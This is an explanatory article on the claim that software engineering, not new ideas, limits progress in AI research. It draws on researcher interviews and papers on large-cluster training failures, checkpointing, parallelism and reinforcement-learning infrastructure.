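# The software engineering bottleneck in AI research

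## How large AI models are built and who does the work

The software engineering bottleneck in AI research is the claim that progress in large AI models depends less on inventing new algorithms than on writing the software that trains them and keeping that software and its machines running. People who build such models often make this claim. If it is true, AI systems that write code well should speed up the development of their successors, but they may help much less if something else is holding the field back.

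A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To set them, training software has the model predict the next token (a short word or a piece of one) in a text, measures the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. The software repeats this across trillions of tokens. Nearly all of the arithmetic consists of multiplying large grids of numbers. This suits graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for video games, because they do thousands of small calculations at once.

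One GPU is far too slow to train a big model and has far too little memory, so companies link thousands of GPUs into a cluster, with a network fast enough for all of them to work on one job. A training run is one such job from start to finish. Small runs take minutes, while the run that produces a flagship model takes weeks or months.

Companies also need chips to serve customers and to run experiments. The computing power used for experiments is called R&D compute.

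### One idea, from hypothesis to finished model

Suppose a researcher wants to change how a model handles long documents. Current language models use the Transformer design, in which attention layers let each token draw on information from earlier ones. The standard layer compares every token with every token before it. A document of 100,000 tokens requires about 5 billion comparisons, and doubling the length quadruples the number. The researcher suspects that most of these comparisons contribute almost nothing, and proposes comparing each token with only 4,000 selected ones, which reduces the total to about 400 million. Such methods are called sparse attention.

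So far this is a hunch. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), written for Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, draws on interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work. One of them described the next step as setting up an experiment with two distinct possible outcomes, which will tell the competing hypotheses apart. For sparse attention, the question might be whether the new model predicts long documents as well as the old one at equal training cost. Deciding how to select the 4,000 tokens and how much loss of quality to tolerate is research.

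The small test that follows is mostly engineering. Someone takes the code of a small working model, replaces its attention layers, trains it for some hours on a few GPUs and compares the scores. Owen asked his interviewees about almost exactly this job as a sample task, and they disagreed about how long it takes. One had spent at least a month implementing different variants of sparse attention. Another thought such work took only hours or days of a project lasting many months.

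The worst bugs at this stage distort results without crashing the program. If the code that selects tokens is off by one position, the layer may receive the token that the model is supposed to predict, which makes the score misleadingly good. If the code drops useful tokens, a good idea looks bad. An interviewee raised the same problem about AI agents. When an agent reports that a new architecture failed, the architecture may not work, or the agent may have made a mistake. The same is true when a human colleague reports a failure. Interpreting results is research, but researchers can't do it unless they trust the code that produced them.

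If the small model does well, the team repeats the comparison at several sizes, each perhaps a few times as expensive as the last, and plots quality against computing power for both designs. Researchers call the fitted curves scaling laws and use them to check whether the advantage holds, shrinks or disappears as the models grow. Small tests can also make a good idea look bad. One of Owen's interviewees mentioned training methods that had never worked on small models but now work on large ones, so a team that drops every idea that fails in a small test will lose some good ones.

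Larger tests also require a different kind of engineering. Making fewer comparisons may not save time, because GPUs are fastest on large, regular blocks of numbers, and much of the chip sits idle while 4,000 scattered tokens are fetched from memory. Someone has to write a kernel, a small program that runs directly on the GPU, for the new layer. One interviewee described reverse-engineering the design of the chips to write faster code for them. Until that work is done, the new layer can run slower than the old one despite a twelvefold saving in arithmetic. The researcher may even have to change the idea to suit the hardware, for instance by selecting tokens in whole blocks, which makes it hard to separate the research from the engineering.

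The team then decides whether to put the change into the main training run. A company can afford few such runs, and a design flaw that appears in the sixth week may force the team to start over. The decision takes research judgement, though managers share in it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in September 2026 that its people still judge which ideas and results to pursue and decide whether to scale up.

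Once the decision is made, engineers must divide the model among thousands of chips, make the sparse layer work when a selected token sits on a different chip, save copies of the run's state and deal with interruptions. Many of the faults are unrelated to any research idea. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes how a single obscure debugging flag caused a routine upgrade to start crashing tens of thousands of training jobs.

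After the main training run, the model continues text well but follows instructions poorly. All later training is called post-training. Part of it uses examples of good answers. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader (such as a set of software tests or another model) scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This requires the model to generate enormous amounts of text, usually with separate software built for speed. Engineers therefore have to implement the sparse attention layer again in that software and make the two versions agree closely, because small numerical differences between them can spoil the training.

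Research in post-training consists of choosing what to reward and checking whether a higher score reflects a real gain or a weakness in the grader. Most of the engineering is building environments, the simulated settings in which a model attempts its tasks. Companies hire specifically for this work. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* that Anthropic was recruiting for one team that builds environments and manages outside vendors, and for another that builds realistic settings for long tasks.

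Real projects are less orderly than this. A bug in the small test can prompt a new hypothesis about its cause, which needs its own experiment, and Owen's interviewees moved back and forth this way. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposed catalogue of research tasks modelled on the US database of occupations, considered sorting the work by stages such as pre-training (the main run) and post-training, but rejected the idea, partly because jobs like writing code for experiments are part of every stage.

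### The kinds of work and the people who do it

Owen sorted what his interviewees did into six areas. The right-hand column below applies them to the sparse attention project.

| Area | What it includes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Creating hypotheses | Choosing a research direction, planning particular experiments | Suspecting that most comparisons are waste |
| Designing experiments | Writing prototypes, making code faster, debugging | The new layer and its GPU kernel |
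| Running experiments | Allocating chips, submitting jobs, watching for faults | Getting time on the cluster, restarting failed jobs |
| Analysing results | Interpreting scores, explaining odd behaviour | Comparing the two scaling curves |
| Communication | Conversations, messages, papers, documentation | Persuading the team in charge of the main run |
| Studying other work | Reading papers and code, attending talks | Finding out who has tried it before |

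The label "designing experiments" is slightly misleading because it includes most of the coding. The work of running experiments varied most between interviewees. Only two of the eight gave it much attention, but both found it a heavy burden, and one kept a large spreadsheet of planned jobs and their times. People who worked on small experiments barely mentioned it. Eight interviews are too few to support statistical conclusions, and only three of the eight interviewees worked, or had recently worked, at large industry laboratories. The list has still held up as a description of the kinds of work. Epoch AI's 2026 catalogue also has six categories and divides them into more than sixty tasks. A glossary entry by Envisioning lists the categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Building has its own category, and "Run" includes keeping clusters healthy and keeping the service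 to customers stable.

Anthropic describes engineering as writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. It describes research as deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out which ideas to try next.

Job titles only loosely separate research from engineering. A research scientist nominally proposes and tests ideas. A research engineer builds and runs the experiments, and often helps decide which ones to run. An infrastructure engineer keeps the clusters, networks, storage and distributed training software working, and may never work on the model's design. In practice, a research scientist who cannot code has to wait for someone who can. When a research engineer finds that an idea runs badly on the chips, they often fix the idea themselves. "Most positions in AI nowadays are a combination of research and engineering," one of Owen's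 interviewees told him, adding that people who do no engineering are almost always managing people who do.

Hiring pages are a poor measure of the balance between research and engineering. In March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson counted research as 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. The largest category at both companies was sales and related work, at 31% and 28%, so the low share for research is weak evidence about the amount of engineering. Open roles are also an unreliable guide to staff numbers, because a single advertisement for a research engineer may lead to ten hires or none. The advertisements do show that the technical work now extends well beyond the model. OpenAI had 21 open roles connected with designing its own chips, and Anthropic wanted a mechanical engineer to direct the cooling design of data centres.

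### From a few chips to thousands

Little of this work existed when models were small. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the current wave of AI, on two consumer graphics cards in under a week. The original Transformer of 2017 needed one machine with eight GPUs. One person could understand the whole system and usually fix it when it broke.

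Companies that put machine learning into products ran into the engineering problem before the people who trained the models did. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015) warned that such systems are quick to build but very expensive to maintain. (Technical debt is programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now but take more time later.) They wrote that a mature system might end up as at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which moves data into and out of the part that learns. Their diagram of a typical system shows the learning code as a small black box surrounded by much larger components.

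The 5% figure is illustrative rather than measured, and it concerns live products that rely on general-purpose packages, so it is weak evidence about training clusters. It also refers to the amount of code, which doesn't show how many hours people spend or what slows them down.

Two other observations in the paper apply better to large AI models. The first is that the parts of a machine learning system are entangled, so "Changing Anything Changes Everything." For example, a sparse attention layer may need different training settings from the layer it replaces, in which case a team that keeps the old settings will misjudge it. The second is that small-scale results rarely reflect full-scale ones. Sculley and colleagues attributed part of the trouble to separating research and engineering roles too much. They recommended that researchers and engineers work on the same team, and often be the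 same people. Owen's interviewees described much the same arrangement nine years later.

By then the largest training runs used thousands of chips. Splitting one model across that many chips, and keeping the run going when some of them failed, had become a specialty.

### Two meanings of "bottleneck"

People who call engineering the bottleneck may mean that it takes most of the hours or that it limits progress more than anything else does. These are different claims, but people often use evidence for one to support the other.

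In a bakery whose one oven is full from midnight to dawn, the bakers might spend most of the night shaping loaves and only a few minutes loading the oven. Shaping takes the most hours, but hiring another baker would only leave more loaves waiting to go in, while a second oven would produce more bread. If the oven instead stood empty half the night, shaping would limit output, even though the bakers' timesheets would look the same.

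Six of the eight people Owen interviewed stressed that planning and forming hypotheses matter enormously to a project, but their descriptions suggest that these take little time. All eight described engineering and debugging as important and potentially slow. The interviews indicate where the time goes, but not whether a laboratory with twice the engineers would make faster progress or just run short of chips or worthwhile experiments sooner.

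The bottleneck can also move to human review. Anthropic warned that this will happen if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. The news site The Decoder, reporting on the same document, said it had already happened at the company.

There are three main views about what most limits AI research. The first is that engineering does, because researchers have more ideas than they can turn into correct, fast code running on reliable machines. The second is that computing power for experiments is the scarce input, so faster coding mostly lengthens the queue for GPUs. The third is that ideas and research judgement are the limit, because neither more code nor more chips will make a badly chosen experiment useful.

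## Why training on large clusters takes so much work

Large training runs provide the most concrete evidence for the view that engineering limits AI research. A company that buys 16,000 GPUs needs software that makes them work as one machine throughout a two-month training run. On a cluster of that size, something breaks several times a day.

### Dividing one model among thousands of chips

Llama 3 405B, the largest model described in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, and each of the H100 GPUs that Meta used has 80 gigabytes of memory. The optimizer, the part of the training software that decides how far to move each parameter, also has to keep running averages for every parameter. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts the optimizer's memory needs at six times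 those of the parameters. Together, the parameters and optimizer need about 5.7 terabytes, the full memory of 71 GPUs, before the software has stored any intermediate results.

Large runs therefore combine several ways of splitting the work:

- Data parallelism runs several copies of the model on different text. After each batch the copies combine their gradients (the adjustments that each copy has calculated), so that all of them make the same change.
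- Tensor parallelism splits a single multiplication of large number grids across several GPUs, which have to exchange partial results within every layer.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each group of GPUs its own block of layers. Text passes from one block to the next, like a car along an assembly line.
- Expert parallelism suits models whose layers contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts. A small router picks a few experts for each token, and the software sends the token to the GPUs that hold them.

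Llama 3 405B has no experts, so Meta's engineers needed only the first three methods for most of the run. Eight GPUs shared each multiplication, 16 of these groups formed a pipeline that held one copy of the model, and 128 pipelines trained on different text. This took 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 GPUs. When the engineers moved to documents of 131,072 tokens, they had to rearrange the GPUs. They divided each document into segments, cut the number of copies from 128 to eight, and spread each copy across 2,048 GPUs.

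The network constrains these choices. GPUs that share a multiplication exchange data constantly, so Meta kept them close together, usually inside one server, where connections are fastest. The copies exchange gradients less often and can use a slower link. Pipelining leaves GPUs idle for part of every step, because each pipeline has to fill and empty. With p stages, m small batches and v separate blocks of layers on each GPU, the ratio of idle time to working time is (p − 1)/(v × m). Sixteen stages with 16 small batches and one block per GPU would leave the GPUs idle for almost as long as they worked. Eight blocks per GPU would cut the ratio to 12%, but the GPUs would have to pass results along more often.

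Even after careful tuning and with everything working, Meta's GPUs reached only 41% of their theoretical peak speed when 16,384 were used together, down slightly from 43% with 8,192.

### Why one fault stops the whole run

Each training step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced, so all the GPUs have to finish one step before any of them can complete the next. If 16,383 GPUs need 20 seconds and one needs 22, the step takes 22 seconds, and the cluster loses as much work as it would from switching off about 1,500 GPUs. If a GPU fails, the others are stuck waiting for its results, and the standard remedy is to stop the whole job and restart it from the last checkpoint. Letting the GPUs run asynchronously would avoid this, but *TrainMover* (Lao, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Alibaba and university researchers, reports no known asynchronous training system in production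 at scale.

Meta counted 466 interruptions to Llama 3 405B in 54 days, or one every 2.8 hours. Wan and colleagues quote this interval as the time between hardware failures, which makes the hardware look worse than it was. Of the 466 interruptions, 47 were planned, for jobs such as firmware upgrades and changes to the dataset. The other 419 were unexpected, one every 3.1 hours. Meta attributed about 78% of those to confirmed or suspected hardware trouble, which works out at one hardware interruption every four hours. GPUs and their memory caused most of the unexpected stops. (The counts in Meta's table add up to 268 GPU faults, or 64% of the total. The paper prints 58.7%, apparently because it gives the wrong percentage for the largest category.)

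The individual machines were fairly reliable. The run used 2,048 servers with eight GPUs each, and each server interrupted it about once every 264 days on average. But because all the servers worked on one synchronised job, these interruptions added up to nearly eight unexpected stops a day.

### From fault to restart

Crashes are easier to detect than hangs. A crashing program usually leaves an error message or an exit code, and Wan and colleagues found that such failures took about a minute to detect. When a program hangs, the GPUs wait for one another and nothing appears in the logs until a timer in the communication software runs out, which can take 30 or 60 minutes. Half an hour of waiting on 16,384 GPUs wastes 8,192 GPU-hours. ByteDance's system therefore looks for indirect signs, such as ten minutes without network traffic between the GPUs, and checks every ten seconds whether any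 GPU has disappeared or overheated.

Next, a person or a program has to find the cause. The GPU that reports the problem is often healthy. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a GPU that times out because another one is stuck loading data and never joined the exchange. An engineer who reads only the error message will blame the network. The same symptom can also come from a broken chip or a programming mistake. Wan and colleagues traced 62 cases of illegal memory access in large jobs and found that 41 came from the users' code and 21 from the infrastructure. Most hangs, 21 of 26, came from the infrastructure.

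Meta's newer tools automate much of this search. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that maps which GPUs are waiting for which others and follows the chain to the one holding up the job. In tests with about 1,500 injected faults, the program identified the right server in 97.8% of cases, though the test jobs used hundreds of GPUs rather than tens of thousands.

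ByteDance took a cruder approach. Its software compares what every process is doing at the moment of a hang, treats those that differ from the majority as possibly faulty, and removes the whole group of machines they belong to. In a job with 9,600 GPUs, that can mean removing eight machines when only one or two are faulty. The waste is tolerable because about 1,200 machines sit idle until the fault is found.

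How a training run recovers from a failure depends on the cause. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on modelling the performance of training runs, distinguishes three types of failure. A crashed process can restart on the same machine, a hardware fault affects a particular machine, and an unknown fault requires the scheduler to place the entire job again. Replacing a machine quickly requires a spare. ByteDance estimates how many machines are likely to fail together and keeps enough spares to cover 99% of cases, which means four for a job on 1,024 machines. Alibaba reserves 6% of its GPUs, according to Lao and colleagues. Continuing with fewer machines is usually unattractive because engineers have tuned how the model is divided for a specific number of GPUs.

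Finally, the job restarts. Lao and colleagues obtained timings from a large cloud provider for jobs on 8,192 GPUs, where an average restart took 6.5 minutes. Stopping and cleaning up took half a minute, and assigning machines took a minute and a half. The remaining four and a half minutes were spent loading the checkpoint, reconnecting the GPUs and warming up the software. These timings don't include the time it takes to find the fault. After the restart, the cluster has to repeat the work done since the last checkpoint.

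### How often to save

Frequent saves reduce the work lost in a failure, but each save may hold up training. Suppose a save stops the run for w minutes, the run saves every t minutes, and it fails every M minutes on average. Saving then takes up a fraction w/t of the time. On average, a failure happens halfway between two saves, so repeating the lost work takes up a further t/(2M). The total time lost is smallest when t equals the square root of 2wM, which is known as the Young–Daly rule.

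For Llama 3's 2.8 hours between interruptions and a one-minute save, the rule gives a save about every 18 minutes. Saving and repeated work each take 5.5% of the time, so the run loses about 11%, not counting restarts. Restarts of 6.5 minutes each would add 4%. Counting only unexpected interruptions is fairer, because engineers can save just before a planned one, but the result hardly changes (a save every 19 minutes and a loss of about 10%).

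Meta reported more than 90% effective training time for Llama 3, which is better than this calculation allows. Its saves probably took much less than a minute. With a five-second save, the same rule gives a checkpoint about every five minutes and a loss of 3%, so the total loss including restarts could stay under 10%.

ByteDance has since developed software that saves with almost no pause in training, by copying the run's state to the ordinary memory of other machines while the GPUs continue calculating. In a test on 16,384 GPUs, a conventional save stopped training for 13 seconds and the new method for 0.02 seconds, so a run can save after every step. *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on locating faults, argues that with such frequent saves, diagnosis becomes the bottleneck in recovery. If a checkpoint is only seconds old and an engineer needs an hour to find the broken machine, the search accounts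 for nearly all the lost time.

### Faults that give no error message

A slow machine can waste more time than a dead one because the run continues at a slower speed. Lao and colleagues cite a ByteDance study in which slow machines made 42.5% of training jobs at least 10% slower. The cause can also be outside the computers. Llama 3's training speed varied by 1–2% over the day because the GPUs slowed down in the midday heat.

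Silent data corruption is worse. A defective chip occasionally returns a wrong number without reporting an error, and the error spreads to every copy of the model when the copies combine their gradients. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of such faults, cites Google's estimate that one occurred every week or two during Gemini training. Salpekar and colleagues recorded 37 interruptions from numerical problems and silent corruption in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. They traced all 37 to seven servers, but individual investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, the only visible damage was a sudden jump in 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion.

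The usual tests miss many of these chips. Wan and colleagues found that Nvidia's diagnostic program caught 70% of them, so ByteDance tries to reproduce the fault with the training job itself. In the paper's example, engineers split 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, into six groups of four, and each group runs a reduced version of the job. The fault appears in the group with machines 12 to 15. The engineers then regroup the machines by the remainder when each number is divided by six, and the fault appears in the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19. Only machine 13 is in both groups, so they conclude that it is the faulty one. The method assumes that only one machine is at fault, which Wan and colleagues say is typical, and that the fault recurs during the test, which is less certain.

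A run can also go wrong when every chip seems to be working. The loss, the measure of prediction error that training is supposed to reduce, sometimes jumps and may never recover. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports that when this happened, the team went back to the last checkpoint before the jump and skipped the next billion tokens of text. This often works, but it doesn't identify the cause, because bad data, unsuitable settings, a programming error and a corrupt chip can all produce the same curve. Meta saw few such jumps with Llama 3 and never had to intervene, so large models don't inevitably have this problem.

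Bugs that make a model slightly worse may not show on the loss curve. For example, adding thousands of small numbers in a low-precision format loses some of the smallest ones to rounding. Meta found several numerical problems in Llama 3 by training with the model divided in different ways and comparing the losses, which should have matched. It then kept the running sums of gradients in a more precise format. After changing the code, ByteDance engineers sometimes rerun the last few training steps and check that the new losses match the old ones to the last bit. Both methods need a correct version to compare against, because they can't detect a mistake that both versions share.

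### What reinforcement learning adds

All of these figures come from pre-training. Reinforcement learning usually requires a second group of GPUs to generate the model's attempts at its tasks, and ordinary computers to run the tools and graders. After the training cluster updates the parameters, it has to send them to every machine that generates answers. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, that is two terabytes per copy.

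Keeping these groups busy is difficult because the attempts vary widely in length. Suppose most attempts at a batch of coding tasks take two minutes and the longest takes 20. A system that waits for the whole batch leaves most of its generating GPUs idle for 18 minutes. A system that starts training on the finished attempts avoids the wait, but the slow attempts then come from an older version of the model, and training can become unstable if that version is too old. Engineers have to decide how much delay to accept and record which version of the model produced each attempt.

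The environments can also fail. A coding task may need a separate virtual machine, a copy of a project, the right packages and a set of tests. If the package server fails for ten minutes, correct programs fail their tests, the grader gives them zero, and the training algorithm makes good answers less likely. The rest of the system receives the same scores as it would if the model had failed at a hard task.

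Reinforcement learning handles some machine failures better than pre-training does. A machine that generates answers doesn't have to synchronise with the others after every step, so if it fails, the run loses a few attempts and can continue. The part of the run that trains the model still has to stay synchronised. Good recovery figures from pre-training therefore cover only part of the work at a company that now spends heavily on reinforcement learning.

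### From a logbook to automatic recovery

In late 2021, engineers did much of the recovery from hardware failures by hand. Meta was training OPT-175B, an open model about the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, on 992 GPUs. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller et al., 2022) reports that hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts over two months, and estimates that they caused more than 70 automatic ones. During a manual restart, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the bad ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. Over the two months, Meta replaced more than 100 servers in a job that needed about 124 at a time.

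The loss also kept diverging, so the team lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and went back to earlier checkpoints. They tried a different optimizer too, but progress stalled and they changed back. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes on the project, describes how the team abandoned its first full-scale run after live monitoring showed major problems, then started another with different settings.

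Meta published the 114-page logbook of the engineers on call during the training of OPT-175B. Glenn Lockwood estimates in his notes on the model, *opt 175b*, that the training job was running for only 52–59% of the period. He assumes that the GPUs always worked at their best reported speed, so the true share was probably higher.

By 2024, a much smaller share of recovery was manual. Meta reported that training Llama 3 needed "significant manual intervention" only three times in 54 days, on more than 16 times as many GPUs as OPT-175B. The paper doesn't define "significant", and the comparison with OPT's 35 manual restarts is rough. The count also leaves out the work of writing the recovery software, watching the run and changing its configuration. But the difference is too large for definitions to explain all of it.

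Better machines and better screening contributed to this, but it is hard to say how much because failure rates vary so much between clusters. Kokolis and colleagues studied two research clusters that Meta had built to the same design. One had 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days and the other had 2.34. For a job on 16,384 GPUs, the first rate implies a failure every 1.8 hours and the second implies one every five hours. They suspected that heavier workloads were wearing out the first cluster, where staff replaced GPUs about three times as often as in the second.

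Failure rates also changed within a single cluster, from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days over 11 months. A faulty driver caused one wave of failures, and a handful of machines with bad network links caused another. A new health check could also make the rate appear to rise, because it caught faults that engineers had previously missed. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes a server room that warmed by about 5°C during training and had significantly fewer failures after the team improved the cooling.

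The table compares the published failure rates. For the two research clusters, the last column is a projection for a 16,384-GPU job. Several rates are calculated here from published counts, assuming eight GPUs per server. The sources differ slightly in what they count as a failure.

| Run or cluster | GPUs in the job | Failures per 1,000 server-days | Time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | about 14 | about 14 hours |
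| Meta research cluster, general use | 16,384 | 6.5 | 1.8 hours |
| Meta research cluster, vision | 16,384 | 2.3 | 5 hours |
| Llama 3 405B, unexpected only | 16,384 | 3.8 | 3.1 hours |
| Later Meta job | about 32,000 | 2.3 | about 2.6 hours |
| Meta at the next scale | about 100,000 | about 6.4 | 18 minutes |

Some of the improvement came from simply keeping track of which hardware caused failures. Kokolis and colleagues looked for servers that repeatedly caused failures but passed the standard checks. They found 40 in the two clusters, and removing them cut the share of large jobs that failed from 14% to 4%. Nvidia reported in *Nemotron-H* (2025) that a service for identifying faulty components and keeping them out of the next restart made failures 3.3 times rarer.

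ByteDance's results show how far conventional automation can go. One training job ran on 9,600 GPUs for three months with up to 97% effective training time. The main parts of the recovery system come to about 40,000 lines of code, by the paper's own counts. The system does some of the work that people once did at night, but other people have to maintain it.

The three-month job had 175 incidents, and 32 of them were changes to code or data or reversals of faulty code. A second job, which trained a larger mixture-of-experts model (the kind that uses expert parallelism), had 125 incidents in one month, including 45 of these kinds. Software can shorten the restart after such a change (from 13 minutes to about one in a test on 16,384 GPUs), but people still decide what to change. The changes are worth making because continued tuning made the first job 1.25 times as efficient as its initial version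 and the second 1.58 times, a far larger gain than eliminating the last 3% of lost time would bring.

Not every smaller team has automated restarts. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of European models, reports that the developers had to resubmit the job by hand after every error. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware trouble almost every week while training on 480 GPUs.

### The load at the next scale

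Meta's later job on about 32,000 GPUs achieved 95–97% effective training time, better than Llama 3's training run on half as many. The same method was no longer good enough when the company moved to about 100,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues put the interval between failures at that size at 18 minutes. A full restart took up to ten minutes, even after heavy work to shorten it, partly because reconnecting the GPUs took about 200 seconds at 98,000 GPUs, up from 17 seconds at 16,000. A ten-minute restart leaves eight useful minutes out of every 18, or 44%.

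This calculation is uncertain. The paper calls the 18 minutes an estimate in one place and production data in another. At the failure rate of the 32,000-GPU job, a 100,000-GPU cluster would fail about every 50 minutes, so either the larger system was much less reliable per server or its failures were counted differently. With 50 minutes between failures and the same ten-minute restart, effective time would be 80%. Early faults in new equipment could explain part of the gap, and engineers might eventually remove many of them.

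The general problem remains even if the exact rate is wrong. Under the Young–Daly rule, the loss from saving and repeating work grows with the square root of the number of GPUs, while the loss from restarts grows in direct proportion to it. If restarts take no longer on a cluster eight times as large, the first loss nearly triples and the second grows eightfold. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also predicts that restarts will account for most of the lost time above 100,000 GPUs. It proposes giving machines overlapping shares of the data, so that others can cover for one that fails. In simulations of up to 600,000 GPUs, this shortened training by 40–50% compared with ordinary duplication, but it still required two to three times the computation of a run without redundancy.

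Meta chose to keep most of the cluster running when a machine fails. Its engineers divided the GPUs into 10 to 20 large groups, each with its own copy of the model, so that only the group with the failed machine stops. Once repaired, that group fetches the current state from a healthy one. It contributes a gradient of zero for its first step back, after which all the copies match again. In an experiment on 98,000 GPUs, this reduced the pause for the whole cluster from ten minutes to three, which Salpekar and colleagues calculate would raise effective time to 80%. They could run only one experiment at that scale, and they tested the effect on the model's accuracy with 256 GPUs.

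Nvidia's standard communication software requires a fixed set of participants, so the team building this system wrote its own software for communication between groups. The team also built a simulator that ran the control software on ordinary processors before the GPUs were available. With it, they found that agreeing on which groups were healthy would take nine seconds at full scale, and they reduced this to 0.7 seconds before the cluster was ready.

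In April 2025, OpenAI released a recorded discussion of GPT-4.5 in which staff said that building a frontier model for the first time had taken hundreds of people. They thought five to ten could now retrain GPT-4, the company's flagship of 2023. They also recalled a rare crash in the GPT-4.5 run that the team eventually traced to a function for adding up numbers in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library.

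The estimate of five to ten people was informal, and nobody had tested it by giving the job to a team that small. It also counts only the people repeating the work, who would rely on software that others had spent years building. Still, it fits Meta's experience. Automation made runs of a familiar size much easier there, and then a larger cluster created new work. Companies could reduce this work by keeping their clusters the same size for a few years, but so far they have used their more reliable software to build bigger ones.

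## The view that engineering limits progress

Cluster failures are the most visible engineering problem in AI research. People who think engineering limits progress say that researchers at every scale, down to a graduate student with one GPU, spend most of their effort making things work, which delays their work on ideas. They give different reasons for this, and the reasons matter because AI systems that write code would remove some of these delays but not others.

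### The argument since 2017

Denny Britz's 2017 essay *Engineering is the bottleneck in (Deep Learning) Research*, which he introduced as a rant, argues that engineering work slows research. Britz had spent most of graduate school turning research ideas into code, and when he raised practical problems, people often told him "that's just an engineering problem; let's move on". He estimated that more than 90% of a typical paper is existing work: datasets, data preparation, evaluation measures and older models used for comparison. He wrote that researchers spend weeks redoing this work when they should only have to do the remaining 10%. They prepare the data again, rewrite and debug the older models, and contact other researchers to ask about tricks their papers left out. He compared this to making a surgeon spend several hours a day typing up patients' paper forms.

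This rewriting also makes the results less trustworthy. Each new version of an old model differs from the original in small ways, such as the starting values of its parameters or the order of the training examples. Britz guessed that a single project introduces hundreds or thousands of these differences. If the new method scores 0.5% better than a figure copied from an earlier paper, nobody can tell whether the method caused the improvement. He didn't think publishing code would solve this, because even if 10,000 undocumented lines reproduce one number, other people can't check or build on them.

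Ross and Forde (2018) pointed out in *Refactoring Machine Learning* that people who use a commercial program every day will complain about a bug until someone fixes it, whereas a research program may run only a few times before publication. They mentioned a paper on the movement of animal groups that had to be retracted because of a minor bug. They proposed that conferences require authors to submit code with automated tests. They also looked for studies of how common bugs are in machine learning research, and of how often research groups review each other's code, but found none, so their case rests on experience with other software. Still, their argument covers delays that wouldn't appear on a timesheet, since a bug that makes a bad method look good can waste the time of everyone who builds on it.

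These complaints were about academic research, where each group repeated the same work and nobody gained much from doing it well. Britz wanted standard frameworks, shared data and automatic evaluation. A company can require its staff to use all of these, so his argument doesn't explain why engineering would still limit a well-organised laboratory.

One explanation is that new research always pushes tools to the point where they stop working well. A beginner may lose days to installing CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming GPUs, while an experienced researcher installs it easily but then loses days to a training job whose processes are all waiting for one another, or to a numerical error that appears halfway through a run. Some researchers believe that the share of time lost to such faults hardly falls with experience, because skilled people attempt more ambitious experiments, which break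 in more complicated ways. Meta faced a similar problem when it made runs on 16,000 GPUs reliable and then moved to 100,000. If this is right, AI systems that fix today's faults will allow more ambitious experiments, and engineering may still take most of the time even as research speeds up.

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, claims more broadly in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) that a great deal of AI research and engineering is "essentially reducible to the engineering of software". His examples of this research and engineering include finding optimisations in complex software, designing and testing training experiments, and building the interfaces through which people use models. He gives no measurements, and asks readers to accept the claim as one of several premises so that he can discuss what follows from them. The premise is most convincing for optimisation, where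 a program either runs faster or doesn't. It is least convincing for designing experiments, because someone has to decide what to learn from the experiment. All of Owen's interviewees expected this kind of planning to be harder to automate than coding and debugging.

In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, says that people judge today's best researchers by their ability to implement their ideas and scale them up in complex infrastructure. He doesn't think this was always true, since AI was much more of a research field before deep learning took off. He expects engineering to become less of a bottleneck over the next few years.

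Lambert also notes that engineering can save money as well as time. Companies have sometimes cut the cost of serving a model by 10–30% after announcing its price. These savings free up chips, and the same kind of work can make training cheaper, as ByteDance's tuning did. A laboratory short of computing power might therefore still gain a lot from better engineers.

### What researchers say about their time

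Owen's 2024 interviews are the best evidence on how AI researchers divide their time. He invited people who had published at leading conferences or had similar experience, and found them through their papers, professional contacts and referrals. Four of the eight people he interviewed had worked on large models, three of them mainly on training and one on evaluation. The others worked on post-training, model design or interpretability (the study of how models work internally). Two were graduate students, and two described their jobs as mostly management.

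Owen spent only 10 to 20 minutes of each hour-long interview asking people to walk him through a typical workday. He was cautious about his finding that planning takes little time compared with coding and debugging, because planning overlaps with reading and designing experiments, which makes its duration hard to define. One interviewee explained that planning can matter a lot even when it is short, because if the topic is uninteresting, the rest of the project will be too. The same person said that implementing UL2, a fairly complex training method, would probably take five rounds of debugging.

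The interviews produced few numbers. The person who had spent a month on sparse attention said that an AI system able to implement and run well-defined experiments would automate "60% of my time". The person who estimated that such work took "hours or days" of a long project expected to save only that much. A third said debugging took "probably like 70%" of coding time, if everything after the first failure counts as debugging.

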